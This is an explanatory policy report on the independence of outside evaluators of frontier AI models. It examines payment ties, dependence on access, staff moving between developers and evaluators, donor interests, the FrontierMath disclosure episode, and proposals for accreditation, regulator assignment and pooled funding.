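A checker may also want to work for the company they are checking. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before changing jobs. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, so the hope of a better job may also encourage good work. A waiting period before checkers can join a company they have checked would deal with the bias towards future employers without closing off careers in the industry. It would limit checkers' job options more in frontier AI, where a handful of developers offer many of the relevant jobs.

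There is less research on dependence on access, but stock market analysts provide a close parallel. *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) found that analysts who issued more favourable recommendations on a company then became relatively better at forecasting its earnings, which suggests that managers were rewarding them with information. The pattern disappeared after an American rule in 2000 stopped companies from disclosing important information selectively. Other things changed in the stock market at about that time, and forecasts are only indirect evidence of what managers told analysts. But the finding supports one of the main arguments for an access guarantee, which is that an evaluator is freer to be critical if the company can't respond by cutting off its access.

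### Which remedies have causal support?

Usually the client chooses and pays the checker, and the checker hopes for repeat business, so it is hard to say which of these three does the most harm. The evidence for remedies is also uneven.

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay, re-checks and accuracy bonuses together | Strong: a randomised experiment | Few evaluators to draw from, and often no agreed right answer |
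| Public inspection of checkers | Fairly strong: comparisons over time and between countries | Needs a skilled inspector that is itself protected from pressure |
| Changing who pays, and nothing else | Mixed | The new payer may have its own agenda |
| Rotating checkers | Weak: a small difference in factory audits, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports | Loses scarce knowledge of a company's systems |
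| More competition | Disputed, with some signs of harm | Losing one developer could cost an evaluator much of its income |
| Equal access to information | Suggestive: a before-and-after comparison | Some information is too sensitive to share widely |
| Disclosure of funding | Plausible but largely untested here | Readers may not know how much to discount a finding |

The small number of clients probably makes the problem worse for AI evaluators than these studies imply. A Gujarat audit firm that lost one plant could look for another among hundreds, but an AI evaluator that lost one of six developers would have few alternatives. But with so few developers, a regulator could look closely at every evaluation, which was impossible in Gujarat.

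## How independent are today's AI evaluators, and who should choose and pay them?

Most organisations that evaluate frontier models have some tie to a company that builds them. For example, the developer may pay for the evaluation, or someone on the evaluation team may have recently worked for the developer. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that doubts about the field's independence remain as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their use of outside evaluators. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

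A tie to a developer gives an evaluator a reason to go easy on it, or sometimes to be hard on it, but does not show that the evaluator did either. Better evidence of bias would be that an evaluator softened a draft after the developer complained, or that a second evaluator found more problems in the same material. Critics have documented many ties in frontier AI, but their cases do not include such evidence. Its absence is only mildly reassuring, because hardly anyone re-checks these evaluations. In Gujarat, the false pollution reports became obvious only when researchers measured the same chimneys again.

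### Payment and other business

Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would work inside Anthropic, red-teaming its models and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

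Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a plan to train 30,000 Accenture consultants for this work, announced a few days after a similar partnership with OpenAI. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

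Accenture would almost certainly fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's own test is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. Accenture might pass that test, since it has many other clients. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the partnership, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet. This is a fair reason to start with direct payment, but it doesn't reduce the conflict of interest.

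According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. But it has used free model access and computing credits from them, and OpenAI is supplying computing power for Apollo Research's placement. An evaluator can hardly test an unreleased model without such help, but a developer that can reduce it after a bad report has leverage over the evaluator.

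A non-profit that refuses payment is probably influenced more by the hope of being invited back than by money. OpenAI picked all four of its November assessors and could pick others next time. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Even an evaluator that publishes all its finances may therefore have a reason to keep the developer happy.

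### People who change sides

Staff move easily between developers and evaluators. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the top companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) collects further cases. The right-hand column of the table gives a rule that would deal with each case.

| Tie | What the evaluator disclosed or replied | A rule that would cover it |
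|---|---|---|
| A METR evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic while helping to assess the company | METR's published disclosures mention the talks | Step aside until the talks end |
| A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation | METR says Christiano joined after the investigation ended | No part in later work on OpenAI |
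| Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which then credited him in a report that covered OpenAI | The report's conflict checklist does not mention his earlier job | Disclose recent employers |
| Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o | Transluce has a published independence policy | Disclose recent consulting |
| An Anthropic employee left to join METR | Companies and safety officials say lab staff are well suited to the work | No work on Anthropic for a set period |

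The job talks are the most troubling case because they took place during the assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest, which is to imagine publishing every detail and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders probably would. But the report, on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its research, alarmed a lot of people, so it does not seem written to please a future employer, though nobody outside METR can tell whether it would have been harsher without the talks.

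METR's answer about Christiano covers the July and August investigation, but METR has since agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If the same investigator works on that examination, the marriage becomes a current tie.

METR filled in the checklist from AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist covers only staff who *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so METR could truthfully answer "No" about the evaluator in job talks. By contrast, the journal PNAS counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts could cover all the cases in the table, but a checklist most needs direct questions about the awkward cases.

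The Forum also has an interest of its own. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the organisations that must meet the standard also wrote it. That may be unavoidable in a new field, though Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest.

Even an evaluator with no history at a company may grow fond of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Keeping evaluators away from staff to protect their independence would therefore make it harder for them to find out what is wrong with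 a company.

### Donors, investors and a hidden sponsor

Evaluators that take no money from developers still need donors. Many belong to a network of organisations that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and treats AI as a major risk. Bak-Coleman describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded an environmental watchdog.

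The comparison has some force, but an oil investor normally wants the watchdog to find little wrong. Someone who has invested in Anthropic and also fears AI could want either a clean report or an alarming one. Curi notes that critics have attacked people at METR for their links to both effective altruism and companies. The first complaint usually implies that METR exaggerates dangers, and the second that it plays them down. To find out which bias is larger, if either exists, someone would have to compare reports on the same model by evaluators with different donors. Few models get enough independent scrutiny to allow this.

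Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for letting donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. An evaluator could easily publish a list of large donors with known holdings so that readers could judge that reply.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's November assessors, has ties to two rival developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Anthropic's stake might make Goodfire harsher toward OpenAI, and the chance of another offer might make it more lenient. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work. The public announcements don't suggest that Anthropic controls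 Goodfire. The ties also matter less than they would for METR, because Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers improve their training.

The most serious failure of disclosure so far involved a benchmark rather than an assessment of a company. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

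Epoch apologised and explained that its contract had kept it from disclosing the arrangement sooner. It said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was setting aside some problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. It noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, so the gap between this result and OpenAI's record score does not prove cheating. The low score suggests that Epoch was willing to embarrass its sponsor. But for several weeks, readers could not have known that the company with the record score had commissioned the test.

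A developer can also benefit from outside evaluators who are completely honest. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations make sense only if regulations require outside audits and action on worrying results, and that evaluation work draws effort away from passing such regulations. Illinois has since enacted an audit requirement, which weakens the argument somewhat. But OpenAI has reportedly cited its hosting of organisations like Apollo as a reason to resist government-led oversight, which is close to what the essay warned about.

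### What each design would change

People have proposed several ways to make evaluators more independent. The table applies them to the two evaluators that Anthropic now hosts.

| Design | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Would probably pass on skill, but could fail a strict test of business ties | Would probably pass, though the paperwork would weigh more heavily on a non-profit |
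| Assignment by a regulator | Anthropic could no longer choose it | Anthropic could no longer drop it, but officials could leave it out |
| A pooled fund or levy | Direct payment would end, but Accenture would still profit from Claude | Could replace some donations and free computing |
| Standing aside and cooling-off periods | Would have to cover colleagues who sell Claude | Would have removed the evaluator in job talks |
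| Re-checks by another team | Could reveal leniency, whatever caused it | The same |

No single design removes all the ties between evaluators and developers. A pooled fund, for example, does not stop developers from offering evaluators jobs, and accreditation does not stop a developer from hiring the most lenient accredited firm.

### Who should count as qualified?

The White House accord requires six companies to bring in outside auditors but does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before work starts, and independent review of the assessors' work. She also warns about firms that evaluate controls they helped to design, which could easily happen with a consultancy.

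Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. If the law required accreditation, Schellman would gain customers and lose some unaccredited competitors. This interest is a reason for caution about Desai's argument, and the same caution applies to the evaluators among Brundage and colleagues. Desai's point about the accord is still correct.

Accreditation would be most useful for evaluators with deep access to a model, since a careless one could leak its weights. Skill is harder to accredit because there is no settled science of frontier assessment, so an accreditor might end up rewarding good paperwork.

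Requiring secure offices and annual reviews could also shut out small groups. A civil society group with five staff can't spread the cost over hundreds of clients, as a large audit firm can. It also doesn't need that security if it only wants to test whether a public chatbot gives worse medical advice to women. Lawmakers could match the requirements to the level of access, with strict conditions for anyone who handles a model's internals and very light ones for tests of public products.

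CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much. The law covers only tools that play a large part in a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18.

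Frontier AI oversight could also become narrow by considering only catastrophes, as the Illinois audits will. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the institute also stopped working on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. If a regulator accredited evaluators only for the risks named in laws like Illinois's, groups that study discrimination would have no category to apply under.

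There is reason to spend more on catastrophic risks, since a bad decision about them might be irreversible and few people can assess them. Doing so does not require excluding people who study other risks. Nguyen and colleagues want public-interest organisations to have seats on a new standards body, and they want protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. They doubt the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear.

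### Who should choose?

If a regulator assigned evaluators, a developer could not reward a lenient one by hiring it again. Suppose six accredited evaluators can test a developer's internal monitoring. Two of them did paid work for the developer in the past year, so the regulator excludes them and picks one of the other four at random. That evaluator's findings do not affect its chance of being picked again the next year. The regulator should exclude evaluators only for work that the developer commissioned. If assigned work also counted, every evaluator would have to leave after a year, just as it was getting to know the developer's systems.

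Officials can have favourites too, and the US government's testing centre is under White House influence, as PBS News reported. An administration that disliked effective altruism could leave METR off the list, or choose a defence contractor that depends on government work. Random selection helps only if the list is fair, so an evaluator refused a place should get written reasons and a chance to appeal.

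ARI's plan for two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, would be a reasonable compromise. If the verifiers disagreed, the public would have some of the evidence about bias that is missing now. However, the plan would require twice as many evaluators.

### Who should pay?

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropy as unpredictable and too small for the job. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. If six developers contributed equally, one that was angry about a report could withdraw only a sixth of the money. But all six could end the fund together, and the Forum is the developers' own industry body. A compulsory levy would be more secure because developers could not withhold it, but a legislature would have to pass it.

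Nguyen and colleagues propose that only neutral, non-industry money pay for the standards that define a safe model, while developers pay for shared testing tools. Experienced public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil rights group such as CDT. Developers would commit both money and access, including access to internal models, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would address evaluators' fear of not being invited back, at least until the agreement ends.

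The proposal borrows from FINRA, which US brokerage firms fund. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the public governors may develop conflicts of interest over time. The people running an evaluation fund would also need to disclose their interests.

The sums needed are modest for these companies. Anthropic's planned investment comes to about $200 million a year. That would pay for up to 200 audits at the moderate level that Brundage and colleagues describe, which is more than anyone has the staff to do.

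### Enough people to do the work

Few outside groups can test frontier models well, partly because most of the expertise is inside the companies that build them, as an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it cannot properly audit work that none of its members understands.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules would make the shortage worse. If nobody could evaluate a company within four years of working there, evaluators would lose many of the people who best understand its systems. But the 48-month rule at PNAS requires authors only to disclose their interests, and they can still publish. Bak-Coleman quotes a useful rule that American heart associations have for their panels of medical experts. A panelist with a tie to a relevant company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations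 it affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's monitoring to an evaluation team and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

Evaluators can be stricter about current conflicts of interest without much disruption. METR has six people at Anthropic, and the team could probably manage without one of them for a few weeks. A waiting period before evaluators may join a developer is harder to introduce, because few people will accept it unless evaluation offers a decent career. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, which US intelligence agencies have used to compete with private salaries. They would also let developers lend engineers to build shared testing tools. That would help quickly but create more of the ties that critics already complain about.

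Re-checks also need skilled people, but fewer of them. A second team could examine a sample of the evidence behind an important conclusion instead of repeating the whole assessment. The evaluator would have to keep its prompts, code and records, and the developer would have to let the second team see them.

Training new evaluators will take years, but the six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December. They will compete for the same few experienced organisations, and some may have to hire firms that have never tested a frontier model.
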